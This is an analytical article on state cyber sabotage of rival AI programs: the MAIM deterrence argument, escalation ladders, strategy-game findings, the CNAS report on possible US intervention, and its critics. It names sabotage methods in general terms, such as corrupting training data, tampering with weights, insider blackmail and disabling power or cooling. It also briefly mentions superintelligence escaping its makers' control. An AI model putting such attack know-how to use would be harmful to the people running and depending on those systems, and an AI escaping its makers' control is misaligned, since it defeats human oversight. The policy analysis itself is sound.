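# Cyber Sabotage of Rival AI Programs as a State Strategy

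## What sabotaging an AI program means, and where the idea came from

Cyber sabotage of a rival AI program is when one state uses computer access to slow, corrupt or disable another's most advanced AI work. Most of the writing on it concerns the United States and China. The premise is that a state with much better AI than its rivals could gain a lasting military and economic advantage over them. Two thresholds recur: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that expected a rival to cross either threshold first might interfere. Strategists disagree about whether governments would do this and whether it would help them.

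The simplest aim is to delay the rival, which gives the saboteur time to catch up, negotiate or prepare defenses. A subtler aim is to let the rival finish on time, but with a model that is weaker than it should be or that fails in ways its builders do not expect. The saboteur may instead want to coerce the rival into stopping, in which case the threat of further damage matters more than the damage already done.

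Degrading a model works only while the victim does not notice, since a developer who finds the corruption can usually repair it. Coercion, however, requires the victim to know that the sabotage was deliberate and what it would have to give up to make it stop. An operation that perfectly imitates an equipment fault may therefore delay the victim's program, but it cannot coerce the victim.

### The parts of a frontier AI project

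A frontier AI project tries to build models at or beyond the most capable level now existing. Its staff start by collecting and filtering data, such as text, program code, images, and problems with checkable answers. The project also needs computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. In an essay on how the United States can keep its lead, the AI company Anthropic calls access to these chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. The chips need cooling systems and roughly as much electricity as a power station produces. Researchers and engineers write the code that turns all this into a model, and few people can do it well.

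During the training run, many thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks or months. The code shows the model a batch of data, measures how far its predictions are from the actual data, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It then repeats the process with the next batch. At this scale, chips and network links fail frequently, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. Developers then train the model further on narrower tasks, test it, and deploy it on more chips. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who has the weights can run it without having paid for the training.

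### Spying, stealing and breaking

Hostile acts against such a project range from reading its mail to bombing its buildings.

| Action | What the attacker does | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copies plans, research results or messages | None directly; work continues |
| Weight theft | Copies the model weights | Work continues, but the thief can now run the model |
| Covert sabotage | Damages data, code or equipment and hides that anyone did so | Work slows or the model gets worse, and staff may blame a bug or bad luck |
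| Overt cyberattack | Disables systems without hiding the attack | Work slows or stops, and the leadership knows why |
| Kinetic attack | Destroys buildings, chips or power supply with missiles, drones or explosives | Work stops until the owner rebuilds or moves |

Strategists call an ordering like this, from least to most severe, an escalation ladder. Espionage and weight theft take information but leave the project running, so neither is sabotage. Weight theft has its own row because it changes the race immediately by speeding up the thief. A developer can also take information from a rival without breaking in. Anthropic, for example, accuses Chinese labs of large-scale "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model.

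In practice the rows overlap. An intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to alter or delete them. A defender who finds the intruder cannot easily tell whether they planned to copy, alter or delete the weights, and the intruder may not have decided yet.

### Deterring, compelling and striking first

Much of the debate is about threatening sabotage in the hope of never carrying it out. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 study from the American research organization RAND Corporation, distinguishes between deterring a state (keeping it from doing something it may want to do) and compelling it (making it do something it may not want to do). A threat that keeps a government from starting a superintelligence project is deterrence, while one that makes it shut down a half-finished project is compulsion. Compulsion is probably harder. The study notes that when a state is already preparing an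 attack, backing down has drawbacks and risks of its own, and the same should hold for a government that has already built the data centers.

Deterrence by punishment works when the target fears the consequences of acting, even if the act would succeed, while deterrence by denial works when the target expects to fail. Mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, rested on punishment, because neither side could stop the other's missiles but each could retaliate after a strike. A threat to wreck an AI project is closer to denial, because the builder would lose the project itself. The threat therefore works only as long as the project stays vulnerable, and the builder can weaken it by making the project harder to penetrate, damage or destroy.

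The RAND study surveys classic theorists, some of whom thought denial was more persuasive than punishment. A would-be attacker can see the forces in its way, but it has to guess the other side's intentions to judge the chance of punishment. That reasoning was based on troops and tanks, and it does not apply well to cyber sabotage. A state cannot reveal its access to a rival's network, because the rival would then close it.

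Another distinction, between preemptive and preventive attacks, concerns timing. According to *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, a state attacks preemptively when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and that striking first is better than striking second. It attacks preventively when a threat is still growing and it would rather fight sooner than later. The study's standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War, and its example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility.

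Writers on AI do not always distinguish "preemptive" from "preventive." *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes states that would "preemptively sabotage" AI projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. By RAND's definitions, most such sabotage would be preventive, because a training run is not an attack and the saboteur fears the position the rival will hold once the run is over.

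Whether sabotage counts as preemptive or preventive matters in law, at least where it amounts to a use of force. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually not preventive ones. *Striking First* records a proposal by some legal scholars to loosen this rule so that a state could act when it is about to lose the ability to forestall a threat, as Israel believed it was before it bombed the Osirak reactor. The proposal had not won wide acceptance when the study came out, but it would appeal to a government watching its rival harden its data centers.

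### From strategy games to a policy debate

Players of strategy games were attacking each other's AI projects several years before the practice had a name. One such game, Intelligence Rising, grew out of a role-playing exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Usually two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among technologies. It may keep either choice secret, and all teams commit at the same time. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and running scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. The technology tree leads up to "radically transformative AI", which in the game means AGI or a set of AI services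 of comparable reach.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events across all of them. In "quite a few games", the runner-up attacked to keep the front-runner from reaching the top of the tree. The attacker was usually a bloc made up of a government and its national company. In the paper's example, China and Tencent learn what Alphabet is pursuing and jointly hack the company, either to halt the research or to be in a position to steal the result if it succeeds.

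Some players went beyond hacking and resorted to troops or, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Many players seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one. Yet the facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilizing than building up arms, perhaps because it happens out of public view. Agreements did not reliably prevent this escalation. Only a few games produced a deal to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, and in those games at least one party with serious research capacity usually cheated.

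The paper does not give a count of how often the runner-up attacked. Its summary uses "often", its detailed results use "quite a few", and *Seeing the future of AI*, an Axios news report on the project, uses "sometimes". The three facilitators openly acknowledge that they helped design the game, ruled on the players' free-form moves, and then wrote the paper partly from memory, with record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

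In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The rules reward winning a race, and the game ends before players face the retaliation that would follow in real life. The games are decent evidence that informed people readily think of sabotage when they believe they are about to lose something permanently, but poor evidence of how likely a real cabinet would be to order it.

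Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the use of force into public view in March 2023, with an article in TIME. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. He called for a worldwide stop to large training runs, and for states to be willing to destroy a data center outside the agreement by airstrike. Such a kinetic attack would enforce a ban that also applied to the states enforcing it. He did not want the issue framed as a conflict between national interests.

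*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that made sabotage a standard topic in AI policy, starts from those interests. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025. They argued that states would sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects to ensure their own survival, even with no treaty to enforce, and that the expectation of sabotage could hold all sides back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after MAD. Covert and cyber operations became the main methods, and missiles became a last resort.

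Critics answered within months. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted the whole mechanism, while AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focused on how hard it is to see what a rival is building. Other writers compared MAIM with the alternatives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors mutual deterrence over a race in one respect, because deterrence slows both sides while a race speeds both up, but warns that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if projects became so secure that only missiles could reach them.

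In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI described a "Threat of Sabotage" world as one of four possible futures. They saw slower AI development and little need for cooperation as its advantages, but rated its risk of war as high and its stability as ambiguous. They preferred an internationally agreed halt. In May 2025, they called the thinking on such a world "nascent".

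Institutions closer to government then took up the subject. RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of expert papers, published as *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025). RAND also began running crisis exercises in which participants meet with a simulated National Security Advisor and work out how the United States should respond to an AI emergency (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

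In June 2026, another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), used game theory to model the rivalry between the United States and China. It treats them as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. When the game is played once, both sides sabotage each other. This result follows from the choice of game, so it depends on the assumption that real payoffs look like this. The results are more informative when Root extends the model. Repeated play, which can sustain cooperation in textbook versions, makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, as do powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as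 misuse or AI systems that do not do what their makers intend.

By late summer 2026, the idea had appeared in recommendations to the US government. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Wilkins (2026) covered the report for the news site Futurism under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The headline goes further than the report's executive summary, which proposes the exercise but does not mention striking data centers.

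There are now four positions in the debate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that each side's ability to disable the other's AI projects can deter both from racing to superintelligence. Yudkowsky, and others with quite different motives, argue that states should be ready to use force against a sufficiently dangerous project if nothing else will stop it. Wildeford and other critics expect threats of sabotage to fail. The fourth camp wants states to prepare to withstand a rival's lead and to agree with that rival on limits both can accept.

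## The case for deterrence through mutual vulnerability

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, offers an alternative to a plan that was gaining support in Washington, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for such a program in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that Americans had come to see AI as a race with China.

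Hendrycks thought such a program would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview from the month the paper came out, he said that China was too close behind for the United States to count on a large lead. He also doubted that the program could be kept secret, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data center in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. Beijing would see the attempt coming, and the case for MAIM starts from how it would respond.

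### The argument in steps

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), reduces the argument to three claims that lead to two conclusions. With the steps drawn more finely, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could overpower every other state.
2. A state that builds superintelligence and loses control of it endangers every state, including its allies.
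3. Other states will recognize both dangers and will act to disable the project.
4. They can disable it, and doing so costs far less than building or protecting it.
5. Therefore a state that bids for dominance through superintelligence should expect to fail, and has good reason not to try.

A controlled superintelligence is so threatening because its owner could invent new weapons quickly. Hendrycks worries most about weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. An AI might find a way to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that works. Either would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, and a promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure that rival. Hendrycks does not expect every dangerous capability to provoke sabotage between superpowers, though. He sees AI that helps make biological weapons as a matter for cooperation,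 because both sides would want to keep it away from terrorists.

A lead of a few months could matter this much because of intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the interview, Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200 people. An AI that matched a world-class researcher could run as 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. A developer that got there first might extend its lead before anyone else could catch up. According to Fortune (2025), Schmidt imagined in a June 2025 speech a competitor only six months behind the United States that expected never to close the gap, and said that such a competitor would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centers.

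This part of the argument depends on recursion being fast. If research still has to wait for experiments, chips and factories, a six-month lead may remain a six-month lead, which most rivals can tolerate. The effect on nuclear deterrence is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But they add that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Unjustified fears could likewise prompt sabotage, because a government acts on what it believes about its rival's project.

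The danger of losing control makes the argument much stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety's summary in its AI Safety Newsletter, presents a dilemma in which rivals are in danger whether the builder keeps control of a superintelligence or loses it. A rival therefore does not need to judge whether the builder's safety methods work. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a friendly government would have reason to object, since an escaped superintelligence would not spare the builder's allies.

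The dilemma does not account for a builder that keeps control and shares the benefits on terms others can trust. Hendrycks accepts this exception. He told Frazier that states might tolerate a project with clear benefit sharing or multilateral management, though he expected that only much later.

### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the ways of stopping a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder. On the bottom rung, intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where, and who works on it. Without this information, a government would not know what to attack or whether it needed to.

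The next rung is covert sabotage. The attacker plants or blackmails an insider, who tampers with training data, model weights or a chip factory, or hackers interfere with the training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the engineers may mistake sabotage for ordinary failure. The paper compares this rung to Stuxnet, the malware that secretly damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program.

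Sabotage is overt when the attacker accepts that the victim will know about it. An overt attacker might disable the cooling system that keeps the chips from overheating, or shut down a nearby power plant. Such an attack can do more damage than a covert one because it doesn't have to look like an accident. But it also creates a political problem for the victim's leaders, who may feel they have to respond.

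The use of physical force separates kinetic attack from overt sabotage. Hacking a power plant can stop the same training run as bombing it, but a bomb is likely to kill people and gives the victim a much clearer claim to have suffered an armed attack. The paper treats strikes on data centers as probably unnecessary. In the interview, Hendrycks called them "pretty needless", which is quite different from the choice Schmidt described in his speech. The next step up the escalation ladder is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

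### Why large projects stay exposed

A state that wanted to win the AI race could try to put its project beyond the reach of sabotage. The paper argues that it would fail, or would fall behind its rivals while trying.

Proponents of deterrence argue that no state can reliably defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so the builder would have to go underground. They estimate that underground construction takes three to five times as long, which means a facility that takes two years to build on the surface would take six to ten. Burial also uses up money that could have bought chips, makes cooling harder and complicates every hardware replacement. Rivals would have years to interfere with the building site. Once the facility opened, an attacker could still reach its staff, software and power supply without a missile.

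The estimate is a good argument against moving a project underground in the middle of a close race, but a weaker one if the state started digging years earlier or expected the race to last a decade.

Hendrycks is just as pessimistic about digital security. He said that a single zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in the messaging app Slack would let China read almost everything at the leading American labs, and that a flaw in the iPhone would expose their key decision-makers. He also said that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the labs' top researchers. He did not accuse them of spying, but thought Beijing could pressure them through relatives at home. Keeping out a superpower might mean dismissing these researchers, requiring security clearances for everyone else and moving the work to an isolated site. He thought this would take many years and that the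 labs would lose much of their workforce.

Most of these examples are about spying. Someone who can read a lab's messages may learn where its training run is vulnerable, but still needs access to the systems that control the run to sabotage it. Besides lax security, Hendrycks and Khoja point to frontier AI's dependence on billions of dollars' worth of specialized hardware. They argue that powerful states could block the supply of this hardware for months or years, and that fixing all these weaknesses would take time and effort away from the race.

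The conclusion that protection is impractical is convenient for the MAIM argument. Hendrycks says he would not want security that could withstand a superpower even if the labs could achieve it, because he thinks it would make the rivalry less stable. Advocates of stronger security dispute both points.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Governments could easily panic and launch a series of attacks on rivals' vulnerable AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose several ways to make the standoff more predictable.

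Both sides should understand the escalation ladder, and each should know that the other understands it. If Beijing knows in advance that Washington might respond to a Chinese superintelligence project with a cyberattack on its data centers, it is less likely to mistake such an attack for the start of a war. Deterrence works only with governments that weigh consequences, which is one reason the paper combines it with tighter control of AI chips to keep them away from terrorists and reckless regimes.

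*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states develop better cyberweapons against AI projects. These could help calm a rivalry, because a government whose only effective weapon is a missile has to choose between bombing its rival and doing nothing. Malware that corrupts a model, or disrupts the software that deals with faulty chips, would give it other choices. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article that accompanied the paper, advises the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of adversaries' AI programs.

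Another proposal is to build large data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the idea that each side should aim at the other's military bases and spare its population. For an AI project, the power supply matters as much as the site. A cyberattack on a power plant that also serves a city would cut off electricity to households, and the victim would find it harder to treat the attack as limited.

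*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states distinguish destabilizing projects from everyday AI services. A data center that answers customers' questions can look much like one that is training a dangerous model, and a rival that cannot tell them apart might attack both. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to show the other what its data centers are doing. It cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations.

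Human inspectors at a frontier AI lab might leave with its most valuable secrets, so *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI systems instead. An inspecting AI would examine the code and commands at the site and issue a short verdict on whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. If both governments trusted the AI and its reporting channel, no other information would have to leave the site. The paper acknowledges that this is speculative. States could go further and install joint off-switches, which would let them stop a destabilizing project without breaking into it.

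Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Like the off-switches, this would require a government to leave its most valuable project open to a rival. A government might agree if it was sure the rival was equally exposed, and if it feared an unrestrained race more than it hoped to win one. Both conditions are hard to meet, especially the second for a government that thinks it is ahead.

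### Preemption without retaliation

By September 2025, several critics had compared MAIM with MAD and concluded that it lacked features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the comparison was mainly a teaching aid. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked that state, so MAIM does not depend on a counterattack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, using the term more loosely than RAND does.

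Their analogy is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That effort shows that a state may act against a program for years without waiting for an attack. It is weaker evidence of how China or the United States would react to similar treatment, because both have nuclear weapons and Iran has none.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that MAIM requires attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack. Retaliation requires attribution because a state has to know whom to punish. But a builder that expects someone to sabotage its project has a reason to hold back even if it would never find out who did it. The builder must still believe that the risk of sabotage is real.

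MAIM also has a more modest goal than MAD. Its advocates want it to prevent a destabilizing race for "some years" while states develop a system they can verify, which might include ways to confirm where chips are and AI-assisted inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would rush to build such a system without a strong reason, and they think the danger of sabotage provides one. Inspections would eventually supplement spying, and the ability to disable a project would enforce the rules. Because MAIM's goal is limited, it may still serve its purpose even if projects are much easier to defend in ten years, provided that verification is in place first.

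Some critics objected that a determined government would race anyway, because it would lose its AI program whether it was sabotaged or gave in to the threat, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even then. The government would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals tied their threats to intelligence recursion in particular, the racing state might choose a less dangerous route. And if it ignored warnings, refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its project, other states would understand its intentions better and could justify stronger measures.

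In this version of the strategy, states would escalate in steps, partly to show how alarmed they are and how much further they are willing to go. They have to communicate this through open attacks or diplomacy, which can include privately admitting to covert sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think every threat needs a precise threshold. They name recursion as an activity that would clearly justify disruption, but they also see value in ambiguity. They note that American generals have said the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test exactly what would qualify. Laws also use imprecise words like "reasonable" and still influence behavior. But everyone would recognize an attack on the power grid when it happened, whereas automated research may arrive gradually inside a company,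 and a government could cross a rival's threshold before it knew the rival had set one there.

### Prediction and advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten or sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. It advises them to preserve their ability to do so and to make the resulting standoff more stable. A reader can accept the prediction without the advice, or the advice without the prediction. For example, someone who expects sabotage might conclude that the United States should harden its data centers immediately, while a reader who thinks governments will do nothing might want them to start preparing.

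The prediction has reasonable support, at least in its weaker forms. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and need little reason to target AI too. Barnett and Scher, who prefer an agreed halt, also think a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default. They observe that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology, and that fear of a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could motivate them as well as fear of the rival.

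Preparing an attack is a much smaller decision than ordering one. In March 2025, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that Chinese officials already thought this way. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they also think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed. The prediction is therefore most plausible once a government is convinced of the danger, which may not happen until late in the rival's project.

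The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's director, Varun Krovi, described the paper as "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. Hendrycks told Frazier that the main task was "socializing" the strategy, so that officials would already understand it when AI became a more urgent concern. *Superintelligence Strategy* is thus meant to help bring about part of what it predicts. This is sensible for advocates of deterrence, since a threat that nobody has thought about cannot deter anyone. If governments do adopt MAIM, therefore, that will not show that they would have arrived at it on their own.

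Hendrycks and Khoja answer their critics by arguing that many complaints about MAIM, such as the danger of attacking on poor intelligence, are really complaints about any race to superintelligence. This is a good defense of MAIM as a prediction, because forecasters are not responsible for the dangers they forecast. Defending it as advice takes more, because larger cyber arsenals and deliberately exposed projects could make a mistaken attack easier to carry out. Advocates of these measures need to show that clearer communication and inspection would reduce the danger by more than the measures add. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that they would, but their essay relies on reasoning and historical comparisons and does not test the claim directly.

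The ability to stop a rival's project may also be worth preserving as a way to enforce an international agreement. *The Closing Window* (2026), which looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, finds that such an agreement would probably need to be backed by credible deterrence and, in extreme cases, military force. Leaders might be reluctant to use force, but those worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement against others. Sabotage would then enforce limits that both sides had already accepted, which is easier to justify than sabotage by a state acting alone.

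The logic of MAIM covers any state that can damage a data center, although most discussion of it concerns two powers. According to Time, Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining superintelligence first but might still threaten whoever was about to. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

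One proposed extension of MAIM would formally include more countries. An international body would gather most frontier compute in a few remote, monitored sites. Its members could vote to shut down dangerous projects remotely, perhaps with as little as 30 percent in favor. Individual states would keep the ability to attack the sites as a last resort. The low threshold would make it hard for a bloc of countries to protect a dangerous project, but it would also let a minority shut down a project that most members considered safe.

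## The case for stopping a rival by force if necessary

Under MAIM, each government would leave its own AI project open to attack. Other advocates of force reject that bargain. Some want one state, usually the United States, to prepare to stop its rival while continuing to build its own AI. Others want every state to stop building dangerous AI, and to use force against any that refuses.

### One state prepares to stop another

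The first idea draws on existing American policy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three beliefs spread through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI would come soon, arrive suddenly, and give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. If all three are true, stopping China from getting there first would justify almost any measure. Washington tried to slow China by limiting its access to advanced chips, which left open what the United States would do if that failed.

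Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, took up that question in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026. He assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, but does not predict whether or when it will arrive. He uses what he calls "informed speculation" to work through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one alone has it, and both have it.

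Only two of Stokes's nine recommendations deal with stopping China or taking its technology. One is the scenario exercise on intervention, and the other is preparing to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI. The exercise would not commit anyone to intervening, and its participants might conclude that no intervention would work. Stokes also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China and tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Without that tracking, officials would have little basis for deciding when to intervene.

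The body of the report goes further than its recommendations. In passages that Wilkins quotes, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the term describes whichever country is behind. Stokes cites an estimate that American models lead by months, so for now his reasoning about laggards applies better to China.

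Stokes also considers bombing data centers with conventional weapons. He warns that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as quoted by the French programming site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

At an online event on September 3, he urged the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify action, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary from the Shanghai news site Guancha. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and reasoned back from the science to the policy.

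The headlines left out most of these conditions. Wilkins's kept the word "consider", but Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the bombing as the official's advice. The headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) called it a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb the data centers, although the article describes advice to examine such measures. "Former Obama official" is also a loose description, since the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) places him on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president.

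The headlines misreported what Stokes recommended, but Stokes did raise the subject of a strike. A government has begun planning a strike once it works out which intelligence would justify one.

Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for using force. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He also doubts that China is racing for it. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but he does not think it guides Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. If he is right on both points, the harm from a war to prevent Chinese AGI would usually outweigh the benefit.

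The case for using force against a rival's AI program is worth examining because officials who have never thought about it may have to decide quickly. In RAND's crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Theft is a milder plan than sabotage, since it would leave China with its AGI and give the United States a copy. It works only if the United States catches up before China's lead becomes decisive. According to Guancha, Stokes concedes that it has been decades since the US government was organized to steal technological secrets.

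### Reactions in Washington and China

Guancha reports two objections from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. He said a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that it would be reckless to attack data centers because of how China might use them in the future.

Stokes accepts the first point, that strikes could drag both countries into a general war. The second is harder to answer, because even a state with excellent intelligence about what a data center is doing today cannot know what its owner will do with the result. The same doubt applies to cyber sabotage, though a mistaken cyberattack would probably kill fewer people.

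Guancha's commentary acknowledged that a think tank report is not government policy, but argued that openly discussing strikes poisons the atmosphere. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media equated using armed force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism.

Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. In Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), he argued that a nuclear bomb is a weapon, while AGI will be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet. This is a good argument that an attack would damage far more than a military program. It does less to remove the motive for attacking, because a technology that improves everything else can also change the military balance.

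The most detailed threat came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He said China should respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as the American mainland, using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead for the mainland strike. He also urged China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped Chinese think tanks would publish their own proposals in reply to CNAS.

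Hu wrote as a retired journalist and private citizen, so his column is poor evidence of what Beijing would do. He said he wanted to prevent war by making an attack unthinkable. In deterrence theory's terms, he answered a strategy of denial with a threat of punishment. He asked for more missiles and warheads and did not suggest that China slow its AI work. His threats all concern military strikes, and he did not discuss how China should respond to hacking, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

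### A ban that states enforce together

In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky argued that if anyone built a superhuman AI with anything like existing methods, everyone on Earth would probably die, whether the builder was American or Chinese and whatever the builder intended.

The ban he proposed therefore had no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the largest computing clusters, track the specialized chips that manufacturers sold, and be ready to destroy a data center that broke the ban. He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a nuclear war, and thought nuclear-armed states should accept some risk of war to enforce the ban.

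According to David Abecassis in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), this plan assumes that other states can detect and interrupt some level of AI progress, and that interrupting it would prevent the development of AI smarter than humans. Governments would also have to believe in the danger, or they would neither sign the agreement nor risk a war to enforce it.

A shared ban has an important advantage over a national plan to stop China, because the Chinese government could comply without losing the race if the United States observed the ban too. If it gave in to an American threat instead, it would fall behind while the United States kept building AI.

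That advantage disappears against a country that never signed the ban. Such a country would see a joint attack on its data centers much as it would see an attack by the United States alone. If the country were small, the ban's members could probably coerce it with sanctions, without using missiles. If it were China or the United States, they would have to threaten a nuclear power and would face the same danger as Stokes's planners.

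### What a threat would need to succeed

Abecassis agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states will act against a rival that develops AI without limits, but he doubts that MAIM would deter that rival. He draws on RAND researcher Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* to list seven conditions for a successful threat, and applies them to MAIM.

| Condition | How MAIM fares, according to Abecassis |
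|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful: recursion may come too late to serve as a trigger |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Poorly: even developers struggle to predict what their next model can do |
| The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly | Poorly: the definition of a "destabilizing" project is imprecise, and the rival can advance in small steps |
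| The deterring state is believably able to carry out the threat | Poorly: sabotage is likely to delay a project without ending it |
| The deterring state is believably willing to carry out the threat | Uncertain: open attacks are dangerous, but gradual escalation could show resolve |
| The threatened cost exceeds the expected gain | Poorly: a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
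| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain: leaders may avoid risks, or fear may drive them to take more |

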